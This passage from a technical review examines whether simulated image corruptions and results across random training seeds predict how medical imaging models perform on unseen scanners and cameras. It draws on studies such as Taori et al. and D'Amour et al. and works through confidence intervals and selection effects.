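| E | 90 | 72 | 81 | +2 | +1 |

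The correlation between the scores on corrupted images and on the unseen scanner is 0.95. But the best-fitting lines are the ordinary score minus 20 for corrupted images and the ordinary score minus 10 for the scanner. The last two columns show how far each model lies from those lines, and the correlation between these columns is exactly zero. A hospital that chose model E for its corruption score would have chosen well, but it could have made the same choice from the ordinary test score.

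Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the real photographs in ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. After correcting for ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to the average corruption and robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. They calculated this correlation from the networks with robust training methods or extra training data. They left out the standard networks because the line that predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy from ordinary accuracy was fitted to them, so they lie close to it by construction.

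ImageNetV2 is a demanding case because the differences to be predicted are small. Among the more accurate networks, the largest effective robustness the paper reports on these newly collected photographs was about two percentage points, and random error can hide a relationship between differences of that size. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural collections, including sets of video frames on which some networks were well above the line.

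Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly than the average across corruptions with performance on newly collected photographs, but networks trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. A corruption may therefore help identify robust models but stop being informative once developers train on it.

### How many models a test needs

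A sound medical version of this test would have five steps:

1. Choose many models that perform the same task, and record whether their developers trained them on any of the corruptions.
2. Measure each model on an ordinary test set, on corrupted copies of it, and on images from a real unseen device, preferably of the same patients.
3. Fit one line that predicts the corruption score from the ordinary score, and another that predicts the unseen-device score from the ordinary score.
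4. Correlate the models' distances from the two lines.
5. Report an interval for the correlation.

For a correlation r from n models, the usual interval starts by converting r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 - r)].

The tester then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n - 3) and converts both ends back to correlations. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from -0.19 to 0.86 for ten models, from 0.17 to 0.73 for 30, and from 0.34 to 0.63 for 100. A correlation of 0.5 across ten models could therefore come from a useless corruption test or an excellent one. Correcting for ordinary accuracy replaces n - 3 with n - 4, which widens the ten-model interval slightly, to between -0.25 and 0.87.

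Even these intervals are too narrow if several models share a design or training set, because ten similar models provide less evidence than ten independent ones. A small device test set adds random error to every model's score, which usually weakens the measured correlation. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss, as the blur example showed, so a tester who wants to predict losses has to compare predicted and actual losses directly.

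### Stronger correlations in two later studies

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better selection of corruptions would improve predictions. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and fine-grained artifacts. Two corruptions shared a category if training a network on either one protected it against similar corruptions.

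They then measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions from the same category and 0.10 for two from different categories. A network that handles one type of blur well will probably handle another, but this is only weak evidence of how it handles altered colours. A benchmark made up mostly of noise and blur repeatedly measures much the same ability.

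Laugros and colleagues next assembled thousands of benchmarks at random and compared them with five collections of real images. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the losses on the real collections, while those with six corruptions from all six categories averaged 0.716. Benchmarks with 18 corruptions, three from each category, reached 0.748. With 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the corruptions were spread less evenly across categories. These gains are consistent but modest, and all come from the same 21 networks.

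Two existing corruption benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with the accuracy losses on ImageNetV2, which conflicts sharply with Taori and colleagues' 0.24. Laugros and colleagues correlated drops in accuracy without fitting a line. They considered this fair because their 21 networks had comparable ordinary accuracy, but the networks range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt, and such networks typically score about 70% and 84% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

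Subtracting the ordinary score removes its influence only if each extra point on the ordinary test brings exactly one extra point on the other tests, as it does in the invented example. More accurate networks generally lose fewer points on ImageNetV2. If they also lose fewer points under corruption, the two drops will correlate because of ordinary accuracy alone. This probably explains part of the conflict, but the two studies also used different networks and corruptions, so only recalculating the later results with the correction would show how much it explains. The device gap has the same problem because it is also a difference between two scores.

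In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained to outline roads, cars and other objects in street scenes photographed in ordinary weather. They used simulated corruptions at severity level 3 and real images taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The paper lists 26 combinations of network parts trained on the ordinary-weather scenes. If each combination counts once, the standard formula gives the following intervals, which the paper does not report.

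| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | -0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | -0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night are a good reason to keep collecting real images of bad conditions, although they conclude from the overall figure that testers don't need to. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, though that difference is uncertain with only 26 networks. A corruption's name is therefore a poor guide to what it predicts. The weak result for brightness is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter and night makes them darker. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025),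 which contains much the same analysis, counts even the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as support for simulation.

These correlations come from raw scores, and the networks range from a 2015 design to much larger ones from 2023. General quality could therefore account for some of the 0.759 correlation, as it accounts for all of the 0.95 in the invented example. It may not account for most of the 0.759, because networks usually cope well with moderately brightened pictures. Their brightness scores should therefore resemble their ordinary scores, yet the brightness scores predicted night performance poorly. Agnihotri and colleagues could settle this by applying the correction to their existing results.

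The studies probably disagree largely because they differ in whether they correct for ordinary accuracy, but the kind of real-world change they test also matters. Snow blurs and covers parts of a scene, much as a simulated corruption does. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of different objects, with no particular blur or noise. A new scanner used on the same patients is more like snow, while a new hospital with different patients is more like ImageNetV2.

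### Medical comparisons

The medical studies closest to a proper test each lack an important part of it. The most detailed concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect early cancer in images from an endoscope, a camera on a flexible tube. For each of 117 other patients, they selected three video frames of the same spot, one each of high, moderate and low quality. The poorer frames were blurred or badly lit, or showed a gullet that the endoscopist had not fully cleaned or expanded.

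The group had previously found that pretraining networks on five million endoscopy images, instead of everyday photographs, made them more robust to simulated lens blur, motion blur and poor lighting. Jong and colleagues then tested the same pretraining, along with two other changes, on real poor-quality frames.

| Network | AUC, high quality | AUC, moderate | AUC, low | Change, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
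| Conventional | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 | -0.12 |
| Trained on varied video frames | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | -0.11 |
| Pretrained on endoscopy images | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.76 | -0.19 |
| Newer architecture | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 | -0.20 |
| All three changes | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 | -0.07 |

Whether the simulated faults predicted the benefit of pretraining depends on how that benefit is measured. The pretrained network's performance dropped more than the conventional network's between high-quality and low-quality frames, but its AUC on low-quality frames was still higher (0.76 against 0.71). The difference in AUC was not statistically significant.

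Taori and colleagues say a robust training method should pass two tests. The model should be more accurate on the new images than the same model trained without the method, and more accurate than predicted by a line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on the new images across many networks. Some of their networks passed only the second test. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist deliberately deceptive images scored an average of 6.7 points above the line but were less accurate than similar networks without that training. The endoscopy pretraining may pass the first test, but applying the second would require many more networks.

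The newer architecture combined a vision transformer with parts of an older design, and the group's earlier work had suggested that it would cope better with varied images. On real low-quality frames, it did significantly worse than the conventional network. However, the best system of all used the same architecture together with the other two changes. Testing one change at a time would not have revealed how well the combination worked.

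The conventional network's threshold also failed on low-quality frames. Its sensitivity fell from 85% on high-quality frames to 47% on low-quality ones, while its specificity rose from 67% to 83%, so its scores had shifted downwards as well as ranking patients less well. Average accuracy under simulated blur would not have shown whether to expect more false negatives or more false positives.

Jong and colleagues compared real frames of the same patients, a strength few studies share. But the frames differed because of how the endoscopists worked, not because of a new device, and the paper does not report the five networks' scores on simulated faults.

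*Will Transformers change gastrointestinal endoscopic image analysis?* covers the same disease and includes more of what is needed to test whether corruptions predict real failures. It compares several transformers and older networks on common corruptions, two internal test sets and two external ones. According to its abstract, the transformers were about as robust to corruption as the older networks and generalized equally well or slightly better. This comparison of the two families doesn't show whether the individual networks that did best on corruptions also did best on the external images.

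*Swin transformers are robust to distribution and concept drift* (2024) describes a similar comparison for rectal cancer. A Swin transformer and a ResNet were about equally accurate on familiar images, so differences in ordinary accuracy should have little effect on the other results. The Swin was more accurate than the alternatives both on unfamiliar images and under simulated colour shifts. But with two models, the same one would do better on two unrelated tests half the time by chance. The Swin's accuracy on the unfamiliar images also rose from 0.83 to 0.87 when the researchers shifted the colours, so the shift did not make those images harder for it.

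Vaish and colleagues compared two added augmentation methods in MRI. The method that did better on simulated artifacts did worse on real scans from other hospitals, though the margins were small.

### Datasets that could provide a better answer

*CheXphoto* (2020) contains real photographs of chest X-rays and digital transformations designed to look like such photographs. Its test set includes both versions of 668 X-rays from 500 patients, so a tester could compare a model's performance on real and simulated photographs of the same X-rays. In *CheXphotogenic*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) ran eight chest X-ray models from different groups on the real smartphone photographs without adapting them. Several models did worse than on the original files, though some still performed comparably to radiologists.

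Running those eight models on the transformed images would complete the comparison, but eight models are too few to measure reliably how closely the two tests agree in ranking them. If the correlation were 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from -0.32 to 0.89, even before correcting for ordinary accuracy. The data would be more useful for checking whether each model misreads the same X-rays after transformation as it does in the real photographs. With 668 images, this check could be much more precise than a comparison of rankings across eight models.

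The totals for skin lesions, from repeat photographs and from image transformations, don't show whether the two tests flagged the same lesions.

In *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms*, Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2023) matched real and simulated images even more closely. They took 366 hip X-rays of six cadavers and worked out the exact position of the X-ray machine for each one. They then used CT scans of the same bodies to simulate every X-ray from the same position, using three programs of increasing realism. The anatomy and viewpoint stayed the same, so only the appearance differed. They also took 60 X-rays of another body on a different make of machine.

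The simulated images were made to train models, and models trained on realistic ones did about as well on real X-rays as models trained on matched real data. The same images could also be used to test whether models' errors on simulations get closer to their errors on the real X-rays as the simulations become more realistic. The images come from only six bodies, so the answer might not hold for other patients.

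### Why the results can differ

A simulated corruption can be much harsher than the condition it imitates. The clearest example is in *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, which describes networks that detect disease in photographs of strawberry plants. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.61 on digitally overexposed images, but between 0.95 and 0.98 on photographs that really were overlit. A developer who relied on the simulation would have rejected networks that worked well in bright sunlight.

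The overlit photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so they may have been easy in other ways. For two of the diseases, the networks were still more than 90% accurate after heavy blurring made the lesions invisible to people, which suggests that they relied partly on the overall colours. The comparison is still good evidence that this simulation did not accurately predict the effect of sunlight, but it doesn't show that the networks recognised the disease.

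A real device can also change images in ways the benchmark's corruptions don't cover, such as several changes at once or a narrower view that leaves a lesion out of the image. Training on one simulated change may not prepare a model for these, just as adding random noise during training did not help with other makers' scanners.

Training a model on a corruption raises its score on that corruption, so anyone comparing models from different companies would need to know which augmentations each company used.

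If the patients or the labelling change along with the device, a weak correlation between results on simulated corruptions and results on real devices may reflect those differences more than any weakness in the simulation.

### Corruptions as tests of specific faults

A corruption test is most trustworthy when it applies the real change to the images. If a hospital plans to store retinal photographs in smaller files, compressing its existing photographs with the same software produces the same images that the model will receive. Resizing, file conversion and any sharpening or contrast filter that the hospital can run on old images can be tested in the same way. These tests can also use the clinic's own threshold.

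*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* tests several such changes on X-rays of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone that fractures easily. Blur, noise and a common contrast-enhancing filter called CLAHE affected the network most. Most of the loss was in precision, the share of positive results that are correct, while the network still detected most fractures. A hospital that switched on CLAHE to help its radiologists could therefore expect more false alarms from a similar network, and could check by testing the network on its own images with and without the filter. The study used a single network, so it doesn't show whether others are equally sensitive.

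Simulation also predicts real failures better when it follows the physics of the machine and has been checked against real images. The simulated FLAIR settings partly meet both conditions. Such a test can predict a drop in performance at a particular setting, even if it doesn't measure robustness in general.

For other known faults, a few real images can help set the severity. Before installing a new detector, engineers could scan a phantom on the old and new machines and measure the difference in sharpness and noise. They could then apply about that much blur and noise to old patient images, instead of averaging over five arbitrary levels. This test would not cover other differences between the machines, but if the model performed much worse at the measured level of blur, that would be a good reason to collect real patient images from the new detector before using the model on it.

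## Telling equally accurate models apart with an unseen retinal camera

Models that differ only in their random seed have almost the same ordinary test scores, so they can be compared on a new device with little correction for ordinary accuracy.

### Ten models and a fifth type of camera

In the 2020 version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random start of fine-tuning, when a network already trained on other images learns the medical task. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The ordinary test set had 3,712 images, and the stress test had 287 images from a fifth type not used in training.

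The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set (comparing standard deviations, z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). They also varied more on the new camera than on most of the individual familiar camera types. D'Amour and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in the 2022 journal version.

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the retinal system as a research precursor to a medical application. The result therefore concerns the common practice of training models and checking them only on randomly held-back images, not a product that clinics were using.

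### Why a small test set spreads the scores

The new camera's test set was about 13 times smaller than the ordinary one, and a small test set can spread scores by chance alone. Write A(i) for the AUC that model i gets on a test set:

A(i) = T(i) + c + e(i)

T(i) is the AUC model i would get with an unlimited supply of images from the same source. The term c is luck that all ten models share, such as an unusual number of faint lesions in the test images. The term e(i) is luck specific to model i, which may happen to do better on these images than on others like them.

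The shared luck moves all ten scores together, so it doesn't affect their spread. The individual luck widens it, and on average the variance between models is the variance of T plus the variance of e. Other things being equal, sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so it is √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times as large on the new camera.

Suppose the chance error that differs from model to model has a standard deviation of 0.0017 on the ordinary set and 0.006 on the new camera. The measured AUCs of ten models with the same true AUC would then vary by about those amounts. Testing all the models on the same images reduces both spreads, but the spread on the new camera is still about 3.6 times as large as the spread on the ordinary set.

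D'Amour and colleagues addressed the difference in size with a z-test:

z = (SD_new - SD_ordinary) / √(SE_new² + SE_ordinary²)

SD is the standard deviation of the ten AUCs, and SE is the uncertainty in that standard deviation. They estimated SE with the jackknife, which recalculates a statistic with each observation left out in turn to see how much it changes. This accounts for the greater uncertainty of a spread measured on few images, but it does not subtract the extra spread that few images create.

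In the invented example, where the models have no real differences, the formula gives a typical z of about 2.1 if the jackknife leaves out one image at a time, and about 2.9 if it leaves out one model at a time. The published z of 2.47 lies between these. This rough calculation assumes that the test used uncorrected standard deviations and that all the spread on the ordinary set was due to chance. Real differences between the models on familiar cameras would lower the z expected from test-set size alone. Even so, the p-value of 0.007 is much weaker evidence than it looks.

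The published plot has the same weakness. It divides every deviation by the standard deviation on the ordinary test set, so any small group of images would look widely spread.

The comparison with each familiar camera type is more convincing because those groups are smaller too. The four types have 3,712 images in total, an average of 928 each. But at least one of them had a spread as large as the new camera's, or larger.

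To check whether test-set size explains the new camera's wider spread, a tester could draw 287 images at random from the ordinary set, with the same numbers of diseased and healthy eyes as in the new camera's set. The tester would then calculate the spread of the ten AUCs and repeat the process several thousand times. If only 1% of the draws produced a spread as wide as the new camera's, test-set size would be an unlikely explanation. D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests, a related technique, for some of the paper's other comparisons.

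### Two models that agree until the camera changes

The calibration results are harder to explain by chance. D'Amour and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities against observed frequencies for two of the ten models. The two models' curves were similar on the training cameras but markedly different on the new one.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two measurements of a photograph, x₁ and x₂, are always equal on the familiar cameras, and a network's score is

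a·x₁ + (1 - a)·x₂.

Every value of a gives the same score, so training cannot favour one over another, and the random seed determines the value. If the new camera lowers x₂ by 0.2, the score falls by 0.2(1 - a), which is 0.02 for a model with a = 0.9 and 0.18 for a model with a = 0.1. As in the mammography example, these uniform shifts change the calibration and the number of patients above a fixed threshold, but not the AUCs.

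Both models were also tested on the same 287 eyes, so a clear difference in their average probabilities would mean that at least one is miscalibrated, as with rescanned slides. The small test set makes it harder to say which. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a single striking pair is evidence that equally accurate variants can diverge, but not that they usually do.

### Fifty networks on corrupted photographs

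Testers simulate corruptions by altering the ordinary test images, so test-set size is not an issue. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet's everyday photographs, using different random seeds. They tested the models on ordinary photographs, strongly corrupted versions from ImageNet-C, and ObjectNet, a collection of unaltered photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

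| Test images | Standard deviation of accuracy, 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.001 |
| The same photographs, pixelated | 0.024 |
| ObjectNet | 0.002 |

The ordinary set has 50,000 photographs, so sampling error in one network's accuracy can't exceed about 0.002. The spread on pixelated images is ten times that, so the networks must differ in how they cope with pixelation. D'Amour and Heller write that performance varied by orders of magnitude more on some corruptions than on ordinary images. That phrase fits the variance, which was nearly 600 times as large, better than the standard deviation, which was 24 times as large and measures the spread in accuracy that a user would notice. They found a similar pattern in a much larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, when they varied only the fine-tuning seed.

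On ObjectNet, the only set of naturally different photographs in the table, the networks' scores were almost as close together as on ordinary photographs, so large differences between variants on pixelated images may not mean large differences on a new camera. Despite their similar scores, pairs of networks disagreed about the same photograph much more often on ObjectNet than on ordinary images. Part of this disagreement is unavoidable, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

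The ranking of the 50 networks also changed from one corruption to another. A network that did well on pixelated images might do poorly with low contrast or motion blur. Averaging over many corruptions can therefore hide differences between the networks. If 16 corruptions each produced a spread of 0.008 and their rankings were unrelated, the spread of the average score would be only 0.002.

### Seeds and scanners in later medical studies

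Several later studies trained medical models with more than one seed, but few did so to test them on a new device. Guo and colleagues came closest, using ten seeds for each scanner comparison. The table compares the standard deviations of AUC for familiar and unfamiliar models on the same group's test images, which largely removes the problem of unequal test sets.

| Test images | Models trained on the same scanner group | Models trained on the other group |
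|---|---|---|
| Head and neck CT, GE | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Head and neck CT, other makers | 0.009 | 0.056 |
| Lung CT, GE | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| Lung CT, other makers | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Prostate MRI, Siemens | 0.033 | 0.089 |
| Prostate MRI, other makers | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| Throat CT, GE | 0.052 | 0.121 |
| Throat CT, Toshiba | 0.128 | 0.053 |
| Chest X-ray, maker "3" | 0.042 | 0.071 |
| Chest X-ray, maker "5" | 0.071 | 0.030 |
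| Breast MRI, GE | 0.085 | 0.086 |
| Breast MRI, Siemens | 0.138 | 0.138 |

In the head and neck, lung and prostate datasets, unfamiliar models varied more in both directions. With ten runs, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if one standard deviation is at least about twice the other, and four of those six differences are that large. In the throat and chest datasets, the spread depended on the training images. For example, models trained on Toshiba scans varied widely wherever Guo and colleagues tested them.

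In the breast results, the spread varied with the test images. This would be expected if each run used a different random selection of test patients, but the paper does not make clear whether the selection changed with the seed. If it did, the figures mix the effect of the seed with the effect of the patients. Most of these models also differed widely in accuracy on familiar scanners. Only the head and neck models were similarly accurate there, as the retinal models were, and they strongly support the retinal experiment's conclusion.

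Variation between seeds is clearer in pathology, although there the hospital changes along with the scanner. Camelyon17 is a public collection of lymph node images for training models to distinguish tumour from normal tissue. Users can tune a model on one unseen hospital and test it on another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) recounts that the benchmark's developers trained a network with ten seeds and found that accuracy varied widely at both unseen hospitals.

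Calibration can depend on the random seed even without a new device. *MVC-Bench* (2026) trained medical vision-language models with three seeds each, keeping the data and settings fixed. Across seeds, the average calibration error had a standard deviation of 2.49 percentage points for a version of MedCLIP and 1.45 for another model, while several others varied much less. The paper suggests that a change in how images are made can amplify this variation.

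*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports the spread between training seeds only on ordinary test images, where it is likely to be smallest. The researchers trained retinal networks with three seeds and found standard deviations in accuracy of 0.002 to 0.007 on 656 of these images, but they used a single seed for all the tests on outside datasets. Their external results could be typical of the method or could partly reflect that particular seed.

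### Averaging the variants

A developer who has trained ten variants can run all of them on each image and average their scores. Suppose a new camera shifts every variant's score by a shared amount b, plus an amount that varies by seed with standard deviation σ. The average of k variants is then off by b plus an error with standard deviation σ/√k. Averaging ten variants shrinks the seed-dependent error by about two thirds but leaves b unchanged, so a clinic would still have to check its decision threshold.

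Averaging models gives the expected gain in stability on ordinary medical test sets. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected results from earlier studies that had repeated their training with different seeds. In two comparisons that did not involve an unseen device, averaging reduced the standard deviation of the Dice score for outlining the prostate from 0.017 to 0.006, and that of the AUC for classifying pancreatic cancer from 0.022 to 0.012.

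D'Amour and colleagues found that averaging all 50 networks never beat the best single one on pixelated photographs. But a developer can identify the best network only by testing on pixelated images. Without such a test, a developer who doesn't average has to pick a network blindly and could end up with the worst of the 50. The main drawback of averaging is computing time, since ten networks take about ten times as long to run as one.

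### Reporting the range

Publishing the spread costs nothing once the variants exist, and it matters most when someone claims that one training method beats another. Sanchez and colleagues added the variation between seeds to a standard formula for the uncertainty in the difference between two methods, A and B:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² - 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

s is how much a method's Dice score varies between patients, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, n is the number of test scans, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. They use s = 0.197 and r = 0.67. With 100 scans and no allowance for seeds, the better method has to lead by about 0.027 for the chance of a reversed ranking to fall below 5%. Allowing for seeds with δ = 0.01 raises the required lead to about 0.036. More scans shrink only the first part of the formula, so even an unlimited test set would require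 a lead of about 0.023.

The seed terms belong in the formula only when the claim is about training methods. A hospital choosing between two finished models will install one of them as it is, so how another training run might have turned out is irrelevant. Variation between runs matters again when the manufacturer retrains the model for an update. The new version comes from another run of the same training procedure, so a good result on the hospital's camera with the old version doesn't guarantee one with the new.

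Some developers decide in advance how large an improvement must be to count. *Nanopath* (2026), a system for training pathology foundation models, treats an increase in its overall score as reliable only if it exceeds 0.004. This threshold is based partly on six training runs whose pooled standard deviation was 0.0017. The retinal study with three seeds set a similar rule and reports that its two new ways of combining networks did not meet it.

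Three seeds are too few to measure a spread well. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the value calculated from them. With ten runs the range is roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times, and with 50 it is 0.8 to 1.2 times. For a new device, the lowest score among the variants is also worth reporting, because a clinic receives only one model and it might be the lowest-scoring one.

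A range measured on one new camera doesn't cover other new cameras. *Artificial Intelligence in PET* (2021), written from the industry's perspective, argues that testing on varied real-world data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so manufacturers need to keep monitoring a model after hospitals install it.

### Choosing a variant takes a second unseen camera

If someone used the retinal experiment to choose which of the ten models to install, the highest score on the fifth camera would overestimate that model's performance. The model would rank first partly because it is better and partly by chance, which also widens the spread of scores when the test set is small.

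Suppose the ten models' true AUCs on the fifth camera have a standard deviation of 0.006, and the chance error specific to each model on the 287 images also has a standard deviation of 0.006. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.006² + 0.006²) = 0.0085. The highest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen model will appear to lead the average model by 0.013. Chance accounts for half of the variance in the observed scores, so on average only half of that lead is real.

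The share of the real lead that remains on a sixth camera depends on the correlation between the models' true AUCs on the two cameras. If the true AUCs vary equally on both, the chosen model's average lead is as follows.

| Where the developer measures the chosen model | Average lead over the ten models |
|---|---|
| The 287 images used to choose it | 0.013 |
| New images from the fifth camera | 0.007 |
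| A sixth camera, correlation 0.5 | 0.003 |
| A sixth camera, correlation 0 | 0 |

Testing the chosen model on new photographs from the fifth camera would show whether its earlier score was partly luck, but not whether it copes with unfamiliar cameras in general or just happens to suit this one. Once the developer has used the fifth camera to choose a model, that camera is part of development, so a fair test needs a camera that played no part in the choice.

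The correlation may well be low. *Predicting is not Understanding* trained a series of different classifiers on the features of one frozen Camelyon17 network. Classifiers that were more accurate at one unseen hospital tended to be less accurate at the other, and accuracy at familiar hospitals was related to neither. A developer who picked the most accurate classifier at one unseen hospital could have ended up with a poor one for the other. However, the method deliberately makes the classifiers differ, so the conflict may be milder among models that differ only by seed.

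Results from outside medicine vary. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one set of test images did no better on average on a second set, with a correlation of 0.03. The paper's own experiments instead measured the share of images for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no small alteration will change a network's answer. The correlation between seeds' shares on different test sets was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another. Whether a model chosen on one test set will also do better on another therefore has to be measured for each task.

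If the clinic owns the fifth camera and will use the model only with that camera, it can check its choice on new patients photographed with it and doesn't need a second camera. The clinic could also use those images to check whether the threshold needs to change, which may matter more to it than a real lead of 0.007 in AUC.
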